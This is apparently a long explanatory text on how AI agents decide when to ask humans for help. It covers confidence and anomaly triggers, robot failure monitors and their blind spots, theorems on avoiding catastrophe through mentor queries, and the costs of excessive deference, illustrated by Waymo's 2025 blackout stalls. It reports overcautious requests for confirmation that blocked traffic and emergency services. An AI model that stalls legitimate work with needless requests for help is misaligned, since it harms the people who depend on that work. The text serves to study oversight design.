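Five triggers used the probabilities from which the policy draws an action. The agent asked when the highest probability was low, when the drawn action's probability was low, when the raw score behind either of these was low, or when the probabilities were spread evenly.

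The other two triggers used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. One took the raw game image as input, and the other took the agent's internal features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network.

The team set the thresholds using each signal's values in training. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was lower than in 80% of training steps, which would mean asking at 20% of those steps. With this kind of threshold, it also asked at close to 20% of steps in the test levels, and other settings matched just as closely. So overall, the agent was about as confident in the levels where it ignored the coin as it had been in training.

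The team compared the triggers at equal query rates instead of penalizing queries, so a trigger could not gain an advantage just by querying more often.

### Asking at random

All seven triggers beat never asking, and the five action-based triggers did so even when the agent asked very rarely. Those five did not differ significantly from one another. The anomaly detector clearly beat them when it used the agent's internal features, but only barely when it used raw images.

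The team then tried an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. It did significantly better than the agents with action-based triggers and about as well as those with anomaly detectors. The earlier Flappy Bird experiments did not include this baseline.

Random asking did comparatively well because an agent with an action-based trigger mostly asked for help at the far wall, where the coin had always been in training, and rarely when it met the coin along the way. Its policy had a clear preference among actions until the agent reached the wall and the level did not end as usual.

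An agent that spends 20 steps near the coin and asks for help at a random 10% of steps has an 88% chance of asking at least once while it is there. An agent that asks equally often, but only at the wall, never asks there. One answer near the coin may not be enough, since it covers only one step, but Trinh and colleagues suspect that early guidance explains most of random asking's advantage.

The detector that used internal features also asked for help throughout the level, but the team found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin. It may therefore have outperformed the action-based triggers because it spread its requests out rather than because it detected what had changed.

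A late request can still be useful in this game, because the expert may have time to lead the character back to the coin.

### What the agent's features left out

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies on the test levels. At every step, each policy chose whether the agent or the expert should act, and it learned from the resulting rewards. Both policies did far better than any of the triggers, and better than the expert playing alone. Most real applications don't allow this kind of training, because the new environment isn't available in advance.

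The table shows how often each policy asked the expert.

| Input to the reference policy | Query rate with the coin visible | Query rate with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given raw images asked for help only when it could see the coin. The policy given internal features seemed to ignore the coin and asked near ledges, where the expert could choose whether and how far to jump. This worked well because many of the levels it learned from had the coin on a ledge.

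Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. In training, the coin's position never affected which action was best, so the agent could earn full reward without tracking it. If they are right, no trigger based on these features can distinguish a test level with the coin in the middle from one without it, so changing the threshold cannot help.

The evidence is indirect, because the features might contain the coin's position in a form that the reference policy failed to use. Training a small model to predict the coin's position from the features would test this more directly. But the position would have been very useful to the reference policy, and the version given raw images did learn to use it.

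The policy with internal features also shows that an agent can ask for help at good moments without recognising what is wrong. It had learned from experience that help is useful near ledges, much as a blind-spot predictor learns that errors cluster among large white vehicles. The label-free triggers had the same features but no experience of where help is useful.

### Deciding at every step who acts

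Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended this work to a benchmark with many more environments. A novice and an expert share one body, which can be a game character or a robot. At each step, a coordination policy μ receives the current state s and the novice's internal features φ, and chooses who acts:

μ(s, φ) = novice or expert.

The body then carries out the chosen one's action. The coordination policy has no access to how the expert reaches its decisions.

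The choice between novice and expert is made again at every step, so the same rule covers handing over control and taking it back. With a confidence threshold, the novice keeps choosing its own action while the expert acts, and it takes over again as soon as its confidence is above the threshold. A confident novice can therefore take control back too early. For example, if the expert steers the CoinRun character towards the coin, the novice may be sure that running right is best and resume control after one step.

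Some systems use different conditions for handing over control and for taking it back. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) traces this design to LazyDAgger, a method for learning from an expert's demonstrations, and uses it for robots. A general policy controls the robot by default, and specialist policies can repeatedly take over for particular phases of a task and then give control back. Like the margin suggested earlier for handovers, separate conditions reduce switching, but they don't correct a confidence score that is high for the wrong reason.

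The benchmark charges for every step on which the expert acts:

score at each step = reward − α × R̄ if the expert acts, and just the reward otherwise.

Here R̄ is the expert's average reward per step in the test environment, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the size of the penalty for using the expert. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 points per expert step, and full expert control scores 10 − 5 = 5 points. With α = 1, it scores 0. A novice that earns 4 points alone does better than full expert control once α is above 0.6. The benchmark measures each method at several values of α and combines the results, so a method that works only when the penalty is close to zero scores poorly.

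### Rehearsing with a weaker novice

Even a simple confidence trigger needs a threshold, and the designer has to choose it without access to the expert or the test environment. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test on the training tasks, using a weakened novice in place of the novice and the fully trained novice in place of the expert. They then use the threshold that scores best in the simulation for the real test.

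The team created the weakened novice by halving the training time in grid worlds and video games, and by using 10 demonstrations instead of 100 in robot-arm tasks. The weakened novice's score on the training tasks had to be at most half the real novice's score on those tasks, and at most five times the real novice's score in the test environment. Checking the second condition requires knowing how badly the real novice does in the test environment. The team left out several environments that didn't meet these conditions, and observed that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of them.

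The rehearsal also may not reproduce the coin problem. A weakened novice makes mistakes because it has had too little practice, and it often has low confidence when it makes them. The CoinRun agent had plenty of practice and was confidently pursuing the wrong goal. A threshold that works well in rehearsal could therefore miss the errors that a blind-spot predictor is meant to catch.

### Twenty-three methods in 19 environments

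Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in three grid worlds, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. The test versions had larger grids, harder levels, or objects with new shapes and colours. CoinRun was one of the games, but its test version had harder levels rather than a moved coin.

No method was the best in more than three of the 19 environments, but in 14 of them the best method was one that used the rehearsal. Random asking, with the probability chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas the anomaly detector with internal features had done better in the moved-coin experiment. So the best trigger seems to depend on what has changed between training and use.

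The team also trained reference policies in the test environments, as in the CoinRun study. Simple triggers came close to these policies in three environments. One was a grid world with a gap in a field of lava, where the danger is easy to tell from safe ground and the novice's confidence drops at the edge. In the robot-arm tasks, no simple trigger matched even the weakest reference policy. The gap was smallest in packing boxes, where the scores were 0.73 for simple triggers and 0.83 for reference policies. In the other four tasks, the reference policies scored at least 21% to 40% higher, depending on the task.

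Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of the process at a time to find the cause. Choosing thresholds with perfect knowledge of their test performance made little difference, except in a few environments such as CoinRun. Replacing the simple triggers with policies trained in the test environment brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule.

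The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The replacement policies were more flexible, but they had also practised in the test environment with the real expert, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. Practice clearly mattered in CoinRun, since nothing in the training levels could have taught a policy to ask for help near ledges.

In 15 of the 19 environments, the reference policies also did better with raw observations than with only the novice's features or action probabilities. The advantage was smallest in the grid worlds, where the observations are so simple that the novice's features retain most of the relevant information. A novice trained only to do a task alone evidently keeps little easily accessible information about when it needs help.

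*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, calls this setting YRC-0 because the agent has no contact with the expert during training. Blind-spot prediction is an easier problem because the helper has already labelled some of the agent's real-world errors.

### When internal features do reveal a failure

Internal features may still be useful in other settings, despite the CoinRun result. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a method for monitoring robots controlled by vision-language-action models. MIND breaks a policy's internal activity into features that each match a concept, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". A monitor trained on successful and failed runs then tracks how long each feature stays active and how often it switches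 on and off. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the policy is about to grasp too early.

In simulated tasks with the policy π0.5, the monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. This result probably differs from the CoinRun result because the robot had to represent the bowl to do its task, while the CoinRun agent never needed the coin.

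These alarms still came a median of 10 steps after the failure began. One reason is that the monitor learned only from the part of each failed run after that point, so it was trained to recognise failures rather than predict them. A simple timer, which raises an alarm when an attempt takes longer than 95% of successful ones, responded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for the features.

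Results on a physical robot were weaker. The main monitors could not be reliably distinguished from chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little to learn from. The best variant caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. Its median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, roughly when the failure began. In a cup-stacking task, it missed every attempt that failed on the first cup.

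*ActProbe* (2026) reports that internal features also mix the appearance of a scene with the policy's behaviour, which makes it harder for a small detector to work on new tasks. Its own detector uses only the robot's planned actions, so it can work with policies whose internals are secret. It would probably not help with the moved coin, because the agent runs right in both failed and successful runs.

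### Early alarms that mean little

An alarm can also come early because the monitor raises alarms all the time. *ReAP* compares monitors by their accuracy and by the average time of the first alarm, as a fraction of the run, with a missed failure counted as 1. These scores are enough to work out how many failures each monitor caught and how often it raised a false alarm. The table shows approximate results for one robot policy, π0, on simulated household tasks.

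| Monitor | Signal | Failures caught | False alarms | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | Action uncertainty | 99% | 93% | 0.16 |
| STAC | Action uncertainty | 94% | 79% | 0.24 |
| ACCEL | Action uncertainty | 77% | 22% | 0.52 |
| RND | Unfamiliar images | 84% | 9% | 0.41 |
| SAFE-MLP | Internal features, with failure labels | 84% | 11% | 0.38 |
| ReAP | Images and planned actions, with failure labels | 78% | 5% | 0.40 |

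Diff-DAgger raised the earliest alarms, but it also raised them in 93% of successful runs. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would catch all failures with an alarm time of 0, but it would be useless because its alarms wouldn't distinguish failures from successes. It would get 0.5 on the paper's combined score for accuracy and timing. The three uncertainty-based monitors were each tested on three policies. Five of the nine scores were below 0.5, and three others were at most 0.513.

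RND learns only from successful runs, yet here it did about as well as SAFE-MLP, which uses failure labels, presumably because many of these failures looked unusual. With another policy, OpenVLA, the balance between early and false alarms was different. FIPER, which combines unfamiliar observations with action uncertainty, caught about 69% of failures with about 7% false alarms, but its average alarm time was 0.81. ReAP caught about 81% at an average time of 0.33, with false alarms in about 27% of successful runs. Whether the earlier warnings are worth the extra false alarms depends on how burdensome an unnecessary request is, as in the one-step asking rule.

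### What a better trigger needs

Several recent detectors try to work without examples of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) learns what successful runs look like and sets a threshold that changes during a run to limit false alarms. The threshold does not put the same limit on missed failures, such as those in runs that look normal.

The opposite error is to treat everything unusual as a failure. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a vision-language model that filters out harmless anomalies. This can remove unnecessary alarms but cannot catch failures that the anomaly detector missed.

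A separate model can also judge whether the robot is making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which needs only successful runs and a description of the task. It checks whether the robot's planned actions stay consistent over time, and a vision-language model answers questions about progress from video. The two checks catch different failures, since a stalled robot can still have consistent plans. In CoinRun, a model given the task of reaching the coin could detect the character jumping over it, even though the agent's features don't include the coin. But a lack of progress usually shows only after something has gone wrong.

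Raw images alone are not enough for the anomaly detector. In CoinRun, a detector given them barely beat the action-based triggers, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. The reference policy could use the same images because it had learned from rewards which pixels mattered.

Failure labels can serve the same purpose. In one test, ReAP's image-based detector had a combined score of 0.635 with general-purpose visual features and 0.671 after it learned further features from successful and failed runs. The general-purpose features mostly grouped images by task, so failed and successful attempts at the same task looked similar. The learned features grouped late images from failed runs together across tasks. Labelling took little work because someone only had to record whether each run succeeded. For each failed run, the training target then rose steadily from 0 to 1. However, this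 method needs examples of failure, which are easier to collect from a robot handling cups than from a car in traffic.

Another option is to train the agent itself to keep track of more than its reward requires. Trinh and colleagues recommend better internal representations but didn't test a way to produce them. Training the agent to predict the next image as well, for example, would give it some incentive to represent the coin.

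The coin was always visible in the images. If no sensor picks up the difference, as with the bad fruit in the 2018 version of Catcher, neither raw images nor richer features can help, and the predictor has to rely on a helper's labels.

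## What asking for help can guarantee

The games in those experiments restart after a failure, but a car can't undo a collision with a person, so it needs a trigger that works before the first serious error. Several mathematical results describe when an agent can avoid such errors while asking for help less and less often.

### Why ordinary guarantees fail

Learning theory usually measures an agent by its regret, the gap between what it earns and what a reference policy would have earned. A typical guarantee is that average regret per step goes to 0 as the number of steps, T, grows. Agents achieve this by trying every action and learning from the bad ones.

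*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example where an agent without help can't be sure of avoiding a trap. The agent has two actions, a and b. In one world, a earns a reward of 1 every time, but using b even once traps the agent in a state where it earns nothing forever. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The agent can't know in advance which world it is in, and whichever action it tries first will trap it in one of them.

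Theorists often avoid the problem of traps by assuming that there are none or that the agent regularly starts over. Others judge the agent only on how well it acts given its past errors. By that standard, a trapped agent performs perfectly, since no action in the trap is better than another.

The agent can also avoid this problem with a mentor, a helper who shows it what to do in the current situation. The agent can then learn that action a is safe without trying action b.

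### Avoiding catastrophe with few queries

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that receives an input in each of T rounds and either acts or asks a mentor for help. An action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs from all rounds is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality people see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was.

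A low average risk is not enough here, because small risks add up over many rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as

log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs),

and require the total, rather than the average, to go to 0 as T grows. The share of rounds with a query must also go to 0. The mentor can make mistakes, but the mentor's payoff must always stay above some positive minimum, μ₀.

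To ask less often, the agent has to apply old answers to new inputs. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a there. The paper's key assumption, local generalization, is that for some constant G and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ G × (distance between x and x′).

In the paper's example, if a doctor says a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location probably is too. The assumption also means that wherever the mentor switches from one action to another, the two actions must be almost equally safe.

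### Why similarity alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret grows without limit, at least in proportion to G√(T/(q + 1)), where q is the expected number of queries. Even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, the agent's worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to 0. This is true even if inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoffs never change.

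The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't infer the safe action in one section from the others. If it hasn't asked for help in a section, it has to guess. With more sections, each wrong guess does less harm, but the agent has to guess more often. The proof therefore uses a number of sections between the number of queries and the number of rounds.

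Suppose G is 1 and the agent asks for help 10,000 times in a million rounds. With 100,000 sections, it can ask in at most 10% of them. It then guesses wrong about 450,000 times, with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 400,000 each time, so it has about a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it asks a million times in a billion rounds, the same calculation gives about a 2% chance.

### When the agent can succeed

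The positive theorem limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. For two actions, it requires the policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and that meets one of two conditions:

- The class has a finite VC dimension d, and the inputs are spread out. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. "Spread out" means that no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under uniform sampling.
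- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, a stricter measure of complexity. In this case an adversary may choose every input.

If each input consists of n measurements, the expected regret is then at most of order

(dG / σμ₀) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

and the expected number of queries is at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + D),

where D is the expected nth power of the largest distance between inputs. Under the second condition, σ drops out. For one measurement, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), while the number of queries grows roughly as T^(5/6).

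The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It draws one candidate policy at random, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor so far. This policy proposes an action.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the input and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. It finds the nearest recorded input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is farther away than a set radius, the agent asks, follows the answer and records it.
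4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The random queries keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one.

Suppose the agent examines spots on X-rays, and the doctor ignores those under 5 mm and orders a test for the rest. The radius is 0.5 mm and G is 0.02 per millimetre. The agent has already recorded "ignore" for a 3 mm spot and "test" for a 7 mm spot. It then meets four more, leaving out the random queries:

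| New spot | Proposed action | Nearest record with that action | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 mm | Ignore | 3 mm | 0.1 mm | The agent ignores it |
| 4.2 mm | Ignore | 3 mm | 1.2 mm | The agent asks and records "ignore" |
| 5.1 mm | Ignore | 4.2 mm | 0.9 mm | The agent asks and records "test" |
| 4.7 mm | Test | 5.1 mm | 0.4 mm | The agent orders a test |

The last decision differs from the doctor's, but it lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008.

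If the agent always proposes what the doctor would do, records with the same answer are more than 0.5 mm apart. The agent then needs at most 20 such questions for spots from 0 to 10 mm. This limit rises to roughly 400 with two such measurements and about 10 trillion with ten.

Over a longer run, the agent needs a smaller radius because it has more chances to make mistakes. For a million rounds with one measurement, the theorem's settings give a radius of 0.0001 and random queries in 10% of rounds.

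Plaut and colleagues also prove that local generalization is necessary. Without it, there could be a single narrow interval where the mentor acts differently and any other action is certain to cause a catastrophe. An agent that rarely asks for help would probably never have asked there. The agent doesn't need to know G, but it does need a measure of distance for which local generalization holds. The paper doesn't settle whether standard anomaly detectors provide one.

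### Adding rewards and lasting consequences

The first model counts only catastrophes, so it doesn't reward an agent for doing its job well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards and lets each action affect later states, possibly forever. Regret is now the gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start in the same state and each follows its own path. An agent that walks into a trap at the first step therefore keeps accumulating regret until the end.

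The new theorem keeps the conditions on the mentor's policy and the inputs and applies local generalization to the chance of reaching each set of next states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret and the number of queries each grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average regret and the query rate both go to 0 as T grows.

The agent never observes payoffs, so the proof can apply the earlier bound to every allowed payoff function at once, including one that counts only a particular set of next states as safe. The agent is therefore almost as likely as the mentor to reach any given set of states. The rewards it loses by ending up in worse states are at most T times a quantity that goes to 0, so the average loss also goes to 0.

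Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when inputs have many dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on queries over a million steps is about 3% of steps when each input has one measurement and 53% when it has ten. With ten, the bound falls to 3% only after about 10³³ steps. The researchers suggest starting with existing data so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation.

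### A mentor who avoids traps but often chooses badly

In both of these models, the agent aims to do about as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent can do much better than the mentor, because the theorem compares it with the best possible policy. The theorem assumes that the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least a small fixed chance of taking the best action in every state.

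The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor, and drops any that become too unlikely. It regularly draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would have some chance of taking that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is on the list, because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the mentor act and learns from the mentor's choice.

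The theorem uses a discount factor γ, so a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one now. The agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps and typically delegates at most on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. Looking 16 times as far ahead therefore only doubles this bound. But the theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses.

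### A pessimist who respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume much less about the world. What happens next may depend on the agent's whole history. The agent's list of models only has to include the true world, and the list can be infinitely long. The mentor's policy has to be on a similar list of policies, but the mentor doesn't have to be safe.

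The agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks if the mentor's estimated result beats its own worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case result is 0. The theorem guarantees that, over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its chance of asking goes to 0, but it doesn't give a rate.

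A separate safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is simple enough to compute, the chance that the agent ever causes it first, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w.

Here w is the initial weight of a model that matches reality until the event and predicts zero reward forever after it. Experience can't disprove this model before the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account. If w is one in a million, reducing the chance to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, but the calculations are intractable for all but very simple models.

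| Result | What it assumes of the mentor | How often the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | A fixed policy from a known, learnable class, with answers that carry over to similar inputs and a positive minimum payoff | Roughly T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times in T rounds |
| Plaut and colleagues, with rewards | The same, without the minimum payoff | Roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times in T steps |
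| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | Roughly (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times in total |
| Cohen and Hutter | A policy on the agent's list of possible policies | With a probability that goes to 0, at no stated rate |

### When identical inputs need different actions

Aliasing undermines all four results because it makes the mentor's choice depend on something the agent can't observe. In the earlier example, one in 50 of the vehicles that look like white vans to the agent is an ambulance. The mentor sees the lights and pulls over only for ambulances.

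The agent in the first model sees the van and the ambulance as the same input, so the distance between them is 0. Local generalization then allows no loss from using the van's answer for the ambulance, however large G is. The mentor also no longer has one fixed action per input. The model lets payoffs vary between rounds, so driving on can be safe today and dangerous tomorrow for the same input, but it requires the mentor to give the same answer both times.

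The agent asks about the first van and records "drive on". When it proposes driving on past an ambulance, the nearest record is at distance 0, so it doesn't ask. If it later also records "pull over" for the same input, the distance check will never trigger for that input again, because both actions have a record at distance 0. The agent will then ask only through random queries. If it queries at random 10% of the time and keeps proposing to drive on, it will pass an average of nine ambulances before it asks about one.

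A better algorithm would not solve this. Suppose that driving past an ambulance causes a catastrophe 1% of the time, which makes the risk 0.02% per apparent van. After the agent passes 10,000 such vans without asking for help, the chance that it has avoided catastrophe is about 14%, and it keeps falling towards 0. The agent can avoid this if one action, such as pulling over, is always available and safe in both cases. But if each unnecessary stop loses some reward, the agent's average regret in the model with rewards won't go to 0.

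A weaker guarantee still holds in both models. If the mentor has only the agent's observations and meets the other conditions, the agent does nearly as well as that mentor, though the mentor would also drive past ambulances. In their extension, Plaut and colleagues list full observability among the assumptions that future work could relax.

Kosoy's theorem fails because it defines a safe mentor in terms of states the agent can fully observe. The mentor acts safely in the real states, but sometimes drives on when the agent observes "large white vehicle". The agent concludes that driving on is safe whenever it observes this, and stops delegating. The argument for avoiding traps still holds if the mentor takes only actions that are safe in every look-alike state, such as pulling over for all large white vehicles. The bound on regret doesn't automatically follow, because what the agent observes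 may not behave like a complete state.

Cohen and Hutter's agent can cope with some hidden information, since its models use the whole history and could include traffic that pulled over a few seconds ago. But the outcome also depends on who chose the action, which violates the assumption that it depends only on the history and the action. The vehicle is always a van when the mentor drives on, but it is an ambulance one time in 50 when the agent does, so data from the mentor make driving on look safer than it is for the agent. The original guarantees still hold if the mentor has no information beyond the shared history.

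The result about unprecedented events doesn't close this gap, because it covers an event only if the history and the action determine whether it happens. If the history doesn't distinguish ambulances from vans, the result doesn't cover "driving past an ambulance". It does cover "driving past a large white vehicle", but the mentor sets that precedent by driving past the first van.

An agent can keep a stronger guarantee if it accepts a query rate that doesn't go to 0. Suppose a blind-spot predictor flags apparent white vans, which make up 5% of all inputs, and the agent asks about every one. If the remaining inputs meet the conditions of the first theorem, the theorem's guarantee still applies to them, and the overall query rate settles at 5%. This approach requires the predictor to flag every blind spot.

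## What too much deference costs

An agent that asks about every apparent white van sends 5% of its decisions to a helper for as long as it runs. The examples so far gave each query a fixed penalty, usually 2. In practice, the penalty depends on how busy the helper is, and requests from other agents can raise it. Deference is excessive when an agent asks, hands over or avoids a situation even though acting alone would have a better expected result after counting all penalties and losses.

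### What makes up the price

A query takes some of the helper's time, and the agent may have to wait for the answer. A car that stops to wait delays its passengers, blocks traffic and may cause an accident. Let t be the time the helper needs to answer and w the wait before a helper is free. If u is the value of a second of the helper's time and v is the loss from each second the car stands still, the price of a query is

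k = ut + v(w + t).

Suppose an answer takes 30 seconds, u is 0.04, and v is 0.025, mostly from blocking traffic. Then k is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 when the wait is 2 seconds, and about 33 when it is 21 minutes. If an error causes a loss of 100 and the helper errs 1% of the time, the longer wait raises the one-step rule's threshold for asking from 3% to about 34%.

A heavier workload can also make the helper's answers worse, which raises the helper's error rate in the same rule. If no answer comes, the task stays undone. A coding agent that asks for permission at midnight may sit idle until its user wakes up.

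Waiting for an answer matters less if the agent can safely carry on in the meantime. In its letter to Markey, Waymo writes that remote staff answer within seconds on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an answer arrives. A car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. This keeps 8.3 operators busy on average. A company with 12 operators can answer 1,440 requests an hour. If requests arrive independently and answer times vary randomly, the average wait is about 1.4 seconds.

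Then a shared event triples the requests to 3,000 an hour. After one hour, 1,560 requests are waiting, and a new one would wait 65 minutes. If the event ends then, the operators need another three and a half hours to clear the backlog.

This calculation assumes that vehicles keep driving and sending new requests while earlier ones are open. If each vehicle stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow larger than the fleet. It levels off when 480 vehicles are moving, because they send 1,440 requests an hour, as many as the operators can answer. The other 520 vehicles are stopped, and each new request waits about 21 minutes. To keep up with 3,000 requests an hour, the company would need at least 25 operators, and about two thirds of them would be idle at any moment on an ordinary day.

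Blind spots make such surges in requests more likely. Vehicles in a fleet run the same software, so a situation that triggers a request from one car will probably trigger requests from every other car that meets it.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still request confirmation from remote staff that it should proceed. The company introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

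According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic lights went dark around noon, and its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

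Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. On the same day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

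SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. It says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

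Emergency personnel trying to reach the company during the surge waited on hold for 53 minutes in one case, according to the television station KTVU. Waymo told city officials that the many requests from its cars had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

In the queue example, every answer is equally useful, but in the outage some robotaxis were blocking others. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, operators may have to free particular cars first. If the car at the front of a line is last in the queue for help, the cars behind it stay stuck even after operators answer them.

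Waymo has not published how many confirmations prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't judge whether the checks were worthwhile before the outage. Waymo's fix suggests that many were unnecessary in a blackout. The company can now mark a region as without power, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals during a regionwide outage.

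One message to the fleet can therefore replace thousands of separate answers. In the queue example, this would bring the load back to about 1,000 requests an hour. But a wrong message affects every car at once, while a mistake by one operator usually affects only one car.

### How much help remote staff can give

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car. The capacity for any one kind of request is lower, because each request goes only to an agent with the right certification. Waymo doesn't disclose how many requests its cars send, so outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity it has.

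What a vehicle does when nobody answers its request for help matters as much as the number of staff. Aurora writes that its trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A truck at the roadside can wait much longer for help than a car in the middle of an intersection.

Even a quick answer can be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had all assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that asking for help can lead to a dangerous action.

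### Too few requests, or too many

Helpers may also do badly because they are out of practice. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reviews what goes wrong when a person and a machine take turns at the same task. A driver who only supervises may look at too little of the road and fail to notice a hazard or anticipate what will happen next. The driver may also mistake which mode the car is in, for instance by expecting it to brake when automatic braking is off. Such errors are more likely when a system has many modes and switches between them automatically, which is another reason to avoid frequent handovers.

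De Winter and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 129 experiments that measured how quickly drivers resume control from an automated car. Evidence that automation erodes driving or flying skills is much scarcer, because a study would have to keep one group from using the automation for a long time. In a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, participants learned to keep a model plane level and pointed straight ahead despite disturbances. After a break of one to two years, they did worse in their first 15 minutes back than at the end of training. People retain this kind of continuous control better than step-by-step procedures.

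In several studies, supervising automated driving improved drivers' awareness, which can happen when they have a reason to stay attentive. De Winter and colleagues suggest that these drivers have attention to spare because they don't have to steer. An occasional unnecessary request for help might therefore help keep a helper alert and in practice.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

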